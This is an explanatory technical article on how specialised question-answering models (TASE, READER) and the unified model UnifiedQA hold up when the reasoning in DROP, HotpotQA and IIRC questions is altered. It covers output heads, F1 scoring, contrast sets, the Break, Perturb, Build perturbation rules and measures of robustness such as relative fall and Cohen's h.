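# Robustness of specialised and unified question-answering models when the reasoning in a question is changed

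## The two kinds of model and how each produces an answer

In language technology research, reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from an accompanying passage. Researchers use it to measure how well a program handles text because the passage limits what the program has to know and the answers are short enough to check automatically.

Around 2020, two designs competed at this task. To build a specialised model, engineers start with a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. They add a separate component, called an output head, for each kind of answer in one dataset, then train the whole model further on that dataset, a step called fine-tuning. A unified model reads text and writes its answer as text, without separate output heads. It is trained on a mix of several question-answering datasets.

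Either kind can score well on questions like those in its training data, but a high score doesn't show whether the model works through the steps a question requires or relies on a pattern that happens to give the right answer. One way to find out is to change the steps, for example by turning "which came first?" into "how many years apart?", and check whether the model answers the new question correctly. Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) ran this test in *Break, Perturb, Build* on two specialised models, TASE and READER, and a unified one, UnifiedQA, using the datasets DROP, HotpotQA and IIRC.

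These models date from 2019 to 2021, and general language models have since become the usual choice. *Visconde* (2022) already prompted GPT-3 with questions from IIRC, and *KGCaRe* (2026) applies large language models to HotpotQA.

### One passage, three questions

One example in *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is part of a report on an American football game, paraphrased here. Denver went ahead on a 43-yard field goal by Matt Prater. John Kasay levelled the score for Carolina from 39 yards, added a 44-yarder just before half-time and settled the game with a 42-yarder in the fourth quarter.

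The question "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?" comes from the dataset. Its answer, John Kasay, is a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of the text. Two other questions, made up here for illustration, have answers that don't appear in the passage. "How many field goals did Kasay kick?" requires counting, and the answer is 3. "How many yards longer was Kasay's longest field goal than his shortest?" requires finding 44 and 39 and subtracting, and the answer is 5. The kind of answer doesn't reliably show what reasoning a question needs, because the span question also requires counting each kicker's field goals.

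The usual score for such answers is F1, which measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers. Precision P is the share of predicted words that belong to the correct answer, and recall R is the share of the correct answer's words that the prediction contains. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), normally multiplied by 100. If a model answers "kicker John Kasay" where the correct answer is "John Kasay", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 80, while the stricter exact-match score is 0.

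For DROP, Dua and colleagues added a rule that sets F1 to 0 when the numbers in the predicted and correct answers do not match. Without this rule, predicting "39 yards" for "44 yards" would earn 50, because one of the two words is correct. When the answer has several spans, the scorer pairs predicted spans with correct ones and averages their scores, so naming only Kasay when the question asks for both kickers earns 50. F1 therefore gives partial credit for names and phrases but almost none for numbers, which matters when comparing averages across datasets with different mixes of answer types.

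### The three datasets

DROP, short for discrete reasoning over paragraphs, has 96,567 questions on Wikipedia passages, many of them football reports or history. Crowd workers wrote the questions and could submit only those that an older reading model, BiDAF, got wrong. In a sample of 350 questions, Dua and colleagues found subtraction in 29%, counting in 17% and comparison in 18%. People score about 96 F1 on DROP. BERT, a pre-trained language model which then led on simpler reading tests, scored 33 when trained only to extract spans of text.

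*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions, most of which need two Wikipedia paragraphs. There are two main types. A bridge question requires an intermediate step. To say when the singer of Radiohead was born, for example, a reader must first work out that the singer is Thom Yorke. A comparison question compares two things, as in "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" About a fifth of the training questions, a subset called *train-easy*, mostly need only one of the two paragraphs.

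IIRC (incomplete information reading comprehension) has 13,441 questions about passages that leave something out. Ferguson, Gardner and colleagues (2020) showed crowd workers a Wikipedia paragraph and the titles of the articles it links to, but not the text of those articles, and asked for questions that would need both the paragraph and the linked articles. For example, one paragraph mentions that the poet Wilhelm Müller fought at Lützen, Bautzen, Hanau and Kulm. The question is which of these battles had the most casualties, and the figures are in four other articles. Because the workers could not see the linked articles, those articles do not always contain the answers.

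The mix of answers differs a good deal between the three:

| Dataset | Text spans | Numbers | Yes or no | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (development set) | 36%, including 5% with several spans | 62% | none | 2% dates |
| HotpotQA (sample of 100) | 94%, including 8% that are numbers | only as spans | 6% | none |
| IIRC (sample of 100) | 45% | 17% | 8% | 30% unanswerable |

The HotpotQA share of yes/no answers comes from a small sample, but *KGCaRe* later found a similar share, with 25 yes/no questions among 500 drawn from the development set.

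HotpotQA and IIRC were also designed to test search, in which a system has to find the right paragraphs before reading them. On IIRC, finding the evidence is much harder than answering from it. Ferguson and colleagues' baseline scored 31 F1 on the full task and 70 when they gave it the right evidence. Geva and colleagues removed search from their comparison by giving each model only the paragraphs or pieces of evidence needed for the original question. A wrong answer in their results therefore means that the model failed to read or reason correctly, or to produce the answer in the required form.

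### TASE: four heads on one encoder

*A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* (Segal, Efrat and colleagues, 2019) introduced TASE, short for tag-based span extraction. TASE first joins the question and the passage into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder, the pre-trained language model RoBERTa-large, then turns each token into a vector that reflects the surrounding text, including the question. The encoder takes at most 512 tokens, so the end of a long passage is cut off, which affects about 5% of DROP. Four heads then take the same vectors as input.

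The single-span head gives each token one score for being the first in the answer and another for being the last. A softmax function converts each set of scores into probabilities, and the head returns the span whose start and end probabilities have the largest product, with the start no later than the end. The input includes the question, so the span can also come from there, which helps with questions of the form "A or B?".

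The multi-span head, which was the new part, labels every token instead. B marks the beginning of an answer span, I its continuation and O everything outside. For "Which players kicked field goals?" it should tag "Matt Prater" and "John Kasay" and leave the text between them as O. (A simpler variant drops the B and works about equally well.)

The training data for this head can be ambiguous. If the text is "X Y Z Y Z" and the correct answers are X and Z, the dataset does not specify which Z is meant, so three taggings fit: BOBOB, BOBOO and BOOOB. Segal and colleagues train the model to raise the total probability of all taggings that fit. At test time, the head searches for the most probable valid tagging.

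The remaining two heads follow those that Dua and colleagues designed for an earlier DROP model. The arithmetic head assigns a plus, a minus or a zero to each number in the passage. To reach 5 in the football example, it must assign a plus to 44, a minus to 39, and a zero to 43 and 42. The network only chooses the signs, and ordinary arithmetic gives the total, so TASE can pick the wrong numbers but cannot add them up incorrectly. The count head is a classifier with ten classes, the numbers 0 to 9, and despite its name it does not go through the passage counting events.

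A further small network estimates which head suits the question. Write q for the question, c for the passage, a for an answer and z for a head. The probability of an answer is then

p(a | q, c) = Σ_z p_head(z | q, c) · p_z(a | q, c)

that is, each head's probability for the answer, weighted by the probability of choosing that head. Take the question about how many field goals Kasay kicked, with invented figures. Suppose the model puts 0.7 on the count head, which gives the answer 3 a probability of 0.8, and 0.2 on the arithmetic head, which gives 3 a probability of 0.1. The total is 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58. The span heads add nothing, because "3" is not in the text.

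The arithmetic head can reach 3 only because 42 − 39 happens to equal 3. Such coincidences matter in training because DROP supplies the correct answer to each question but not the method for reaching it. Dua and colleagues therefore trained their heads by rewarding every method that produces the right answer. This rewards subtracting one field-goal distance from another to answer a counting question, and it rewards a count head that outputs 5 for the subtraction question. A model can therefore learn some wrong methods along with the right ones, and ordinary test questions may never reveal them.

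| Question about the football passage | Answer | Suitable head in TASE |
|---|---|---|
| Which kicker kicked the most field goals? | John Kasay | single-span |
| Which players kicked field goals? | Matt Prater, John Kasay | multi-span |
| How many field goals did Kasay kick? | 3 | count |
| How many yards longer was Kasay's longest than his shortest? | 5 | arithmetic |
| What was the average length of Kasay's field goals? | about 41.7 yards | none |
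| Did Kasay kick more field goals than Prater? | yes | none |

The last two rows show the limits of the design. The heads can add and subtract but not multiply or divide, so they cannot answer a few of the questions in DROP, such as one about a movement of 60,000 adherents that lost 75% of them (the answer is 15,000). They cannot produce a count of ten or more unless the number appears in the text or a signed sum happens to equal it. The same is true of a date that the reader has to work out, such as the day after 2 March 1992. There is no head for yes/no answers, and a model trained on DROP never needs one. A span head could still return "yes" or "no" if the word appeared in the input, which is presumably how the version of TASE that Geva and colleagues trained on IIRC answers yes/no questions.

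The design works well on the types of question it covers. On DROP questions with several answer spans, Segal and colleagues' single-span model never got the whole answer right, while TASE with both span heads did so 58% of the time. On the full DROP test set, TASE reached 83.6 F1. But a model with a head that can express the right answer may still reason incorrectly. For example, when asked which two nationalities had the same number of immigrants in Bahrain, TASE returned Filipinos and Pakistanis, with 45,000 each, but also Indonesians, with 8,000.

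### READER: two heads

In *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering*, Asai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) designed READER as the last stage of a system that searches Wikipedia by following links from one paragraph to the next. READER takes the paragraphs found by the search and puts them into BERT with the question as one text, so the encoder can relate a name in one paragraph to a fact in another.

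An answer-type head then chooses between yes, no, span and no answer. If it picks yes or no, that word is the output, so the type head alone answers the question about Iron Maiden and AC/DC. If it picks span, a second head finds the start and end positions in the same way as TASE's single-span head. These options cover everything in HotpotQA, but READER cannot produce a number that is not already written in one of the paragraphs. It can report which of two galleries opened first, and it can give the number of years between the openings only if the text contains that number.

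The heads are thin layers on a shared encoder that does most of the computation, so they are not separate experts. *What's in Your Head?* (Geva, Katz and colleagues, 2021) examined the output of READER's span head on yes/no questions, where the system normally ignores it. In 60% of cases, the head's five best spans covered all the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence for the answer. The figure was 54% when the span head was trained without the type head. Training the type head therefore changes the encoder in a way that affects the span head's output, though the effect in this case is modest.

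### UnifiedQA: text in, text out

Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020), in *UNIFIEDQA*, objected to building the answer format into the model. They argued that datasets differ in format and in the knowledge they require, but that the underlying language understanding and reasoning are largely the same. If so, training on multiple-choice questions should help a model extract spans, and using a separate model for each format wastes training data.

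Khashabi and colleagues started from T5, a pre-trained model that takes in text and generates text one token at a time. The largest version, which they used for most experiments, has 11 billion parameters. Every input is plain text, with the question first, then a separator, then the passage. Multiple-choice options, marked (A), (B) and so on, come directly after the question. Earlier work with T5 put a label at the front of each input to identify the task. Khashabi and colleagues left it out, so the model has to infer from the wording whether the answer should be a yes, a name or one of the options.

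Eight seed datasets supply the training questions, in four formats:

- Extractive, where the answer is a span: SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 (the second includes unanswerable questions)
- Abstractive, where the answer may need words that are not in the passage: NarrativeQA
- Multiple choice: RACE, ARC, OpenBookQA and MCTest
- Yes/no: BoolQ

DROP, HotpotQA and IIRC are not among them.

The seed datasets range in size from about 1,400 training questions in MCTest to 130,000 in SQuAD 2.0. Each question's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the size of its dataset, which keeps the large datasets from dominating training. On average, a batch therefore holds equal numbers of questions from all eight datasets. Khashabi and colleagues report 100,000 training steps with batches of eight, so each dataset contributes about 100,000 examples. At that rate, training repeats each MCTest question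 about 70 times but doesn't cover all of SQuAD 2.0.

UnifiedQA did about as well on the seed datasets as separate T5 models of the same size, one per dataset, so one model can replace several. On twelve datasets outside its training, it averaged 60.7, against 45.8 for the best model trained on a single format. Most of that gap comes from three yes/no datasets, on which models never trained to give yes/no answers predictably did badly, so it is not strong evidence of shared reasoning. On the other nine, UnifiedQA averaged 56.4 and the model trained only on multiple choice averaged 54.4.

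Leaving out one seed dataset at a time supports the same conclusion. Without BoolQ in training, the score on BoolQ fell from 90.2 to 8.3, while the scores on the other seed datasets hardly changed. The model could probably still understand the BoolQ questions but had never learned that they call for a yes or a no. Some skill seems to carry over between formats, but the training data has to include the form of the answer.

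UnifiedQA can write any short answer, including all those in the table that no head of TASE can produce, but it has no calculator for arithmetic. TASE selects 44 and 39 and leaves the subtraction to ordinary code, whereas UnifiedQA has to generate the "5" itself, and its seed datasets offer little practice in doing so. The 11-billion-parameter version scored 32.5 on DROP without training on it, while the best model trained on DROP at the time scored 89.1. Geva and colleagues therefore tested UnifiedQA both as released and after fine-tuning a separate copy on each of the three datasets.

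## Building the altered questions

Before changing a question, a tester has to decide what the change should do to the correct answer. Researchers call any deliberate change to a test question or its passage a perturbation. It can give the question a different answer, leave the answer as it was, or destroy the meaning so that nobody could work out an answer. For the football passage, in which John Kasay kicked three field goals and Matt Prater one, the options could look like this:

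| Intended effect | Example | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| A different answer | "Which kicker kicked the fewest field goals?" instead of "the most" | A model that still answers "John Kasay" has missed a difference that matters |
| The same answer | "Which kicker made the most field goals?" | A model that stops answering "John Kasay" has reacted to a difference that doesn't matter |
| No answer | The original question without the passage | A model that still answers "John Kasay" didn't need to read |

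*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts two tests from software engineering. Each test changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. For example, replacing one place name in a tweet with another should not change a program's rating of the tweet's mood. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the rating more positive. In both tests, the tester doesn't need to know the correct rating, because they only compare the program's outputs before and after the change.

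### Changes that should leave the answer alone

Paraphrasing is the obvious way to reword a question without changing its answer, but it is hard to automate. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, point out that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. In a user study reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), participants compared altered texts with the originals. Methods meant to preserve meaning did so in 94% of the altered texts. With riskier methods, only 39% of the texts still fitted the original label, while 12% needed a different label and 49% no longer made sense.

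Recent tests therefore use a language model to check the altered text. *AgentDiff* (2026) applies five kinds of change: paraphrasing the question, replacing words with synonyms, reordering words or clauses, changing the spacing or capitals, and inserting irrelevant text. A judge model then removes any version that changes the underlying question. *perturber* (2026) tests edits that a user could make by accident and lists cases where they turn correct answers into wrong ones, even though a judge model had rated the two versions as equivalent. One edit, labelled confusable words, changed about fifty answers on each model but barely moved average accuracy, because it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. The researchers could see the damage only by comparing the answers one by one.

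The tester can also change the passage instead of the question. Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. In one passage, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. They added that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". This doesn't affect the answer, but the reading model BiDAF switched from Elway to Dean. Across sixteen models, sentences like this reduced the average F1 score from 75 to 36. People lost about 13 points on the same test, much of which Jia and Liang attributed to ordinary mistakes. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, take their altered passages from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only revisions that still contain the answer to at least one question.

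A wrong answer in these tests can reflect different weaknesses. Jia and Liang call a model oversensitive if a harmless change of wording makes it answer wrongly, and overly stable if it fails to detect a change in meaning, such as XXXIV in place of XXXIII. The Jeff Dean sentence doesn't change the correct answer, but a model that gives a wrong answer because of it is overly stable. A model that gives the old answer to a new question has the same weakness.

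A single word can determine whether an altered question tests a model's ability to keep its answer or to change it. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) gives the example "Who was the Norse leader", whose answer is Rollo. The answer should stay the same for "Who really was the Norse leader", but not for "Who wasn't the Norse leader".

### Changes that destroy the meaning

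A high score on damaged input is a bad result. *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2019) describes shuffling the words of the passage, the question or both. Shuffling removes the grammar but keeps every keyword, so a model that still does well can't be depending on sentence structure. Sen and Saffari also cut the question down to its first half, its first word or nothing.

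In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested models that received only the question or only the passage. Models given only the passage got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, an older reading benchmark.

Such a result is evidence about the dataset at least as much as about the model. It shows that a shortcut exists, meaning a pattern that gives correct answers without the intended reasoning, but not that a model uses the shortcut when it has the whole question and passage. Testing whether it does requires a question that still makes sense but for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

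### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed such a test. A contrast set consists of small variations on one test example, usually with different correct answers. Write x for the original question with its passage, x′ for a variation and y′ for the correct answer to that variation. Let d(x, x′) measure how different the two inputs are, and let ε be a small limit on that difference. A contrast set is then any sample from

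{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

and the tester normally picks variations for which y′ differs from the original answer y. Gardner and colleagues give no formula for d. They leave it to experts to judge what counts as a small but meaningful change. They also recommend counting how often a model gets every question in a set right, a measure known as consistency.

Small changes matter because datasets have gaps that let a model answer by using shortcuts. In DROP, 2 is the most common answer to "How many...?" questions, and questions about the order of two events tend to follow the order of the passage. A lightly edited question keeps most of the wording that made the shortcut work but has a different correct answer.

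For DROP, three people spent about 16 hours writing and checking 947 variations, which form 623 contrast sets. They used three strategies:

- **Adding a step.** Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, reproduce an example about auction prices for paintings by Jean-Michel Basquiat. The original question is how much more a painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008, and the answer is $1,077,500. The new question is how much more a painting sold for in 2016 than those two combined, and the answer is $29,177,500.
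- **Reversing part of the meaning.** "Shortest" becomes "longest", or "how many countries" becomes "which countries".
- **Changing the order of events.** In one passage, the Spanish regain Bahia in the spring of 1625 and repulse the English at Cadiz that autumn. The edited passage moves Cadiz to the winter of the year before, so a question about which came first now has the opposite answer. Sometimes the writers only swapped the order in which the question names the events, which leaves the answer unchanged.

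In a sample of 100 variations, 38 added a step, 37 reversed part of the meaning and 25 changed the order of events.

Gardner and colleagues distinguish these sets from adversarial examples such as the Jeff Dean sentence, where the tester tries to change the model's answer without changing the correct one. They wrote the variations without looking at a model's answers, so that the sets would not target one model's weaknesses.

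Gardner and colleagues also warn that a contrast set cannot prove that a model is reliable. A wrong answer proves that the model doesn't handle questions of this kind reliably, but a full set of right answers proves much less, because nobody can write every possible variation and the model might fail on one that was left out. They note that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

A low score could also mean that the variations are harder or badly written. To check this, the researchers answered original and altered questions from four of their ten datasets. The people who answered were not the ones who had written the variations. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the variations, a much smaller drop than most of the models had. DROP was not one of the four datasets, so the check is only indirect evidence about its variations.

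Writing variations by hand takes expert time, but Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could write them. They argued that a program can paraphrase, but that changing the correct answer usually requires a model that can already do the task. Large language models have only partly overcome this problem. Gill and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo, a 2024 model, to add reasoning steps to DROP questions. One of them judged 53% of the results valid, while a group of language researchers accepted 78%, compared with 84% of the versions written by people. Even the valid ones were easier for OpenAI's o3-mini, which answered both the question and its variation correctly in 76% of the pairs with a machine-written variation and 60% of those with a human-written one.

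### One question through Break, Perturb, Build

Geva and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by changing a list of reasoning steps instead of the question. They often don't need to answer the new question from scratch, because they know the old answer and exactly what has changed. When that isn't enough, they can answer the new question one simple step at a time.

Take the question "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" The method has four steps.

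**Parse the question.** A language model rewrites the question as an ordered list, in which #1 and #2 stand for the results of earlier steps:

1. when was Hughes-Donahue Gallery founded
2. when was Art Euphoric founded
3. which was first of #1, #2

**Alter a step.** A rule replaces step 3 with "the difference of #1 and #2". The other steps stay the same.

Another language model turns the altered list back into a question in ordinary English: "How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded was Art Euphoric founded?"

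To compute the new answer, a reading model finds the two founding years in the text, and ordinary code subtracts the earlier from the later. With the invented years 1989 and 1996, the answer would be 7.

Only one step has changed, but the new question has a different structure and a different kind of answer. A program that swapped words in the original question could hardly have produced it.

The example also shows how a new question can rest on a false assumption. The model that writes the question has no access to the passage, so it cannot check which gallery is older. The assumption would be false if Art Euphoric opened first.

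### The notation for reasoning steps

The lists follow Question Decomposition Meaning Representation (QDMR), a notation that Wolfson, Geva and colleagues designed in *BREAK It Down* (2020). A decomposition is a sequence of steps, and the last step returns the answer to the whole question. Each step performs one of 13 operations and can refer to earlier results. For instance, "select" finds a set of things, such as touchdowns, and "filter" keeps those that meet a condition. "Project" looks up a property, such as the head coach of a team. "Aggregate" counts or adds up a set, "arithmetic" combines two numbers, and "Boolean" returns true or false.

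Wolfson and colleagues built the BREAK dataset by paying crowd workers to decompose questions from ten datasets. The workers saw only the question, without the text, table or image that contained the answer. They could use words from the question, 66 common words such as "if" and "for each", and references to earlier steps. BREAK has 83,978 decompositions. Experts reviewed 500 of them and found 97.4% correct.

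For questions about text, BREAK also has a coarser version that merges some steps. "Return the birthdate of Jane" is then a single step, rather than one step to find Jane and another to look up her birthdate. Long phrases in these questions often match phrases in the passage, and splitting them gives a reading model more chances to make a mistake. Geva and colleagues trained their parser on the 23,828 coarser decompositions. About 60% of these have only one or two steps, which leaves fewer steps for the rules to change.

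The parser is a fine-tuned version of BART, a pre-trained model that takes in text and writes text. It scores 77.3 out of 100 on SARI, which measures how well the words it adds, keeps and removes match those in a human decomposition. A second copy of BART learned the reverse task, turning a decomposition into a question. Both learned from training questions from DROP and HotpotQA but none from IIRC, so results on IIRC show how well the method works on an unfamiliar dataset.

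The second model needed extra training because some altered decompositions were unlike anything in BREAK. For example, DROP has no yes/no questions, but one of the rules produces many of them. Geva and colleagues used simple text patterns to make 4,315 more training examples. One pattern turns "How many touchdowns were there in the first quarter?" into "If there were two touchdowns in the first quarter?" That isn't a normal English question, and the same phrasing appears in the final test. A model might therefore fail some of these questions because of the odd wording rather than the reasoning.

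### The six rules

Geva and colleagues wrote rules only for kinds of reasoning that already occur in the datasets, since they saw little point in testing a model on operations it had never met. These are their examples, with some of the wording shortened:

| Rule | Original question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| AppendBool: add a yes/no comparison with a number | Kadeem Jack plays in a league that started with how many teams? | Did Kadeem Jack's league start with more than two teams? |
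| ChangeLast, to arithmetic: replace the last step with a calculation | Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric? | How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded was Art Euphoric founded? |
| ChangeLast, to Boolean: replace the last step with a yes/no check | How many years after Madrugada's final concert did Sunday Driver become popular? | Did Sunday Driver become popular in the same year as Madrugada's final concert? |
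| ReplaceArith: swap addition and subtraction | How many more native Hindi speakers are there than native Kannada speakers? | How many native Hindi and native Kannada speakers are there in total? |
| ReplaceBool: change "both" to "neither" | Can Stenocereus and Pachypodium both include tree-like plants? | Do neither Stenocereus nor Pachypodium include tree-like plants? |
| ReplaceComp: reverse a comparison | Which group is smaller, people or households? | Which group is larger, people or households? |
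| PruneStep: remove a step | How many adults live in Cunter, excluding seniors? | How many adults live in Cunter? |

Unlike the other rules, PruneStep usually makes the question simpler. In the Cunter example, it removes the step that excludes seniors. If a model answers the longer question correctly but fails the shorter one, that suggests it didn't reach its correct answer through the expected steps.

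### Working out the new answers

For four of the rules, the old answer often determines the new one.

AppendBool compares the old answer with another number. To get that number, the rule adds 1, 2 or 3 to the old answer, subtracts 1, 2 or 3 from it, or multiplies or divides it by 1, 2 or 3. It then picks one of five comparisons: more than, less than, at least, at most, or not equal to. Kasay kicked 3 field goals, so the answer to "more than 2?" is yes and the answer to "less than 2?" is no. One question with a numerical answer can produce many new questions.

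ReplaceComp uses a standard program for analysing sentences to find the two things that the question compares. The new answer is the one that was not the old answer. For example, if the question is whether there are fewer households or people, the answer changes from "households" to "people".

ReplaceBool can derive the new answer from the old one only when the old answer is "yes". If both plants can be tree-like, it is false that neither can, so the new answer is "no". If the old answer is "no", the new answer could be either, because one of the two plants might still be tree-like. Every answer derived this way is therefore "no", and a model that always answered "no" would get all of them right.

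ReplaceArith searches the passage for two numbers whose sum or difference equals the old answer, then does the opposite calculation. If the old answer was 250 and the passage contains 400 and 150, the new answer is 550. Two unrelated numbers may fit by chance, so Geva and colleagues discard an example if more than one pair fits. They also discard it if the old answer is below 10, because such a small number may come from counting. The question about Kasay's longest and shortest field goals would be discarded for this reason, since its answer is 5.

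The remaining cases include everything that ChangeLast and PruneStep produce, as well as sums with more than two numbers. For these, the method has to carry out the altered list one step at a time. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) notes that BREAK has correct answers only for whole questions, not for the steps in between. Geva and colleagues therefore trained a RoBERTa-large model on SQuAD and BoolQ to answer the simple questions. Ordinary code handles comparisons and arithmetic, and each result replaces its # reference in later steps.

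To remove doubtful results, the method drops an example if a step that needs a number receives a name, or if the final answer is longer than eight words. It also excludes types of step that often gave wrong answers when the researchers inspected them, such as looking up a property that isn't a number.

This reading model supplies 61.8% of the answers for HotpotQA, 22.5% for IIRC and 5.8% for DROP. The DROP figure is low because AppendBool, which never uses the reading model, produces most of that set. Among DROP examples from the other rules, the share is about 70%. When the reading model supplies the answer, the test partly measures whether the tested model agrees with it. TASE also uses RoBERTa-large, so it could make some of the same mistakes as the reading model, and the test would count those as correct.

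### Constraints when the answer is unknown

Sometimes the method can't find a new answer but can still say something about it. Geva and colleagues call this an answer constraint, and it works much like the directional tests of Ribeiro and colleagues. They use four:

- The answer must be a number, when ChangeLast has added a calculation.
- The answer must be yes or no, when ChangeLast has added a yes/no check.
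- The answer must be at least as large as the old one, when ReplaceArith has turned a difference into a sum.
- The answer must be no larger than the old one, when ReplaceArith has turned a sum into a difference.

If a model correctly reports 250 more Hindi speakers than Kannada speakers and then gives a total of 200, the total must be wrong, because it can't be smaller than the difference. The tester doesn't need to know how many speakers there are. Satisfying a constraint between two answers proves little, however, because a model can do it by answering "yes" to every yes/no question.

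Geva and colleagues generated 3,323 constraints for DROP, 550 for HotpotQA and 56 for IIRC. Of the DROP constraints, 2,398 require only that the answer be a number, and 925 concern the number's size. Nearly all the HotpotQA and IIRC constraints require the answer to be yes or no.

### How many questions, and how good

The method produced 61,231 new questions with answers for DROP, 8,488 for HotpotQA and 2,450 for IIRC. These come from 63.5% of the original development questions in DROP, 70.2% in HotpotQA and 45.1% in IIRC. Those original questions have an average of about 11 variations each in DROP, 2.6 in HotpotQA and 5.2 in IIRC.

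To check the quality, Geva and colleagues drew a sample for each rule and dataset, and three crowd workers judged each example. An example counted as valid if at least two of them approved it. The workers agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The table gives the number of examples for each rule, with the share of the sample that was valid in brackets:

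| Rule | DROP | HotpotQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppendBool | 56,205 (97.2%) | 2,754 (98%) | 1,884 (98%) |
| ChangeLast | 85 (55.1%) | 408 (84.5%) | 43 (76.7%) |
| ReplaceArith | 390 (79.6%) | none | 1 |
| ReplaceBool | none | 127 (97.6%) | 1 |
| ReplaceComp | 1,126 (90.2%) | 362 (88.5%) | 14 (71.4%) |
| PruneStep | 3,425 (82.4%) | 3,777 (85.8%) | 507 (88.4%) |
| Total | 61,231 (85%) | 8,488 (89%) | 2,450 (90.3%) |

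(The HotpotQA counts for the separate rules add up to only 7,428, and Geva and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

AppendBool accounts for 92% of the DROP examples, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects one rule. The overall validity figures overweight the rarer rules, which make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set. If each rule's validity rate in the sample holds for all its examples, about 96% of the full DROP set is valid, but only about 83% of the examples from rules other than AppendBool are.

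The differences between rules make sense because AppendBool and ReplaceBool need only the old answer and some simple logic, whereas ChangeLast needs a very different question and a reading model to answer it. On DROP, the workers approved only 38 of the 69 ChangeLast examples they checked, so any result for that combination is based on very few good questions.

Checking an example takes a median of 31 seconds, which Geva and colleagues describe as roughly ten times faster than writing contrast sets by hand. But Gardner and colleagues report that writing took one to three minutes per example for most of their datasets, which suggests that checking is two to six times faster. The larger advantage is that a tester can produce tens of thousands of examples and check only a sample.

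### What the method cannot alter

The method requires a question with more than one reasoning step. "Where was Barack Obama born?" has only one, so there is nothing to remove, reverse or recombine. The method also drops questions when no rule fits them or when it can't find an answer. As a result, questions with a numerical answer or a comparison between two things are more common among the altered questions than among the originals.

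A wrong decomposition can also lead to a wrong question, and a good question can still get a wrong answer. To see how much the parser contributed to these mistakes, Geva and colleagues inspected up to 60 examples for each rule and dataset, half of them valid and half invalid. The decomposition was correct in 82.0% of the invalid examples for DROP, 82.9% for HotpotQA and 75.5% for IIRC. Most of the faults must therefore have come from the later stages, where the method writes the new question and works out its answer.

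Between 7% and 11% of the valid examples had a faulty decomposition. The question and answer were fine, but the recorded steps were not the ones the original question required. In those cases, the name of the rule may not describe what changed, which adds some uncertainty to comparisons of a model's scores across rules.

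## Scoring the answers and comparing two models fairly

On DROP, the F1 score of TASE falls from 83.5 on the original questions to 54.8 on the altered ones. The score of the UnifiedQA model that Geva and colleagues fine-tuned on DROP falls from 33.9 to 8.1. Which model is more robust to changed reasoning depends on how the tester measures the fall and whether both models answered the same questions.

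### The fall in points and the fall as a share

F is the score on the original questions, and F′ is the score on the altered ones. The fall in points is F − F′, and the relative fall is (F − F′) / F.

| Model | Original F1 | Altered F1 | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASE | 83.5 | 54.8 | 28.7 | 34% |
| UnifiedQA, fine-tuned on DROP | 33.9 | 8.1 | 25.8 | 76% |

TASE lost slightly more points than UnifiedQA, but UnifiedQA lost three-quarters of a much lower score. Both measures depend on a model's starting score. UnifiedQA could not have lost more than 33.9 points, so the fall in points tends to make weak models look more robust. The relative fall tends to make them look less robust, since a loss of 5 points is 6% of TASE's score but 15% of UnifiedQA's.

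The relative fall is a common choice, and Wu and colleagues use it for their passages from Wikipedia's edit history. But Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out two problems with calculating it for each question and then averaging. First, it treats equal gains and losses differently. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is 700%. Second, it has no value when a model gets the original question wrong and some variations right, because that would mean dividing by zero. Testers usually leave such questions out, which can bias the average.

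Ackerman and colleagues suggest Cohen's h instead, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. With scores written as numbers from 0 to 1, it is

h = 2 arcsin √F′ − 2 arcsin √F

A rise and a fall between the same two scores give values of the same size, and h exists even when F is 0. For the two DROP results, h works out at −0.64 for TASE and −0.67 for UnifiedQA, which is nearly a tie. (Cohen's h is meant for proportions such as the share of correct answers. F1 on DROP is close to one, because most of the answers are numbers and usually score either 0 or 100.)

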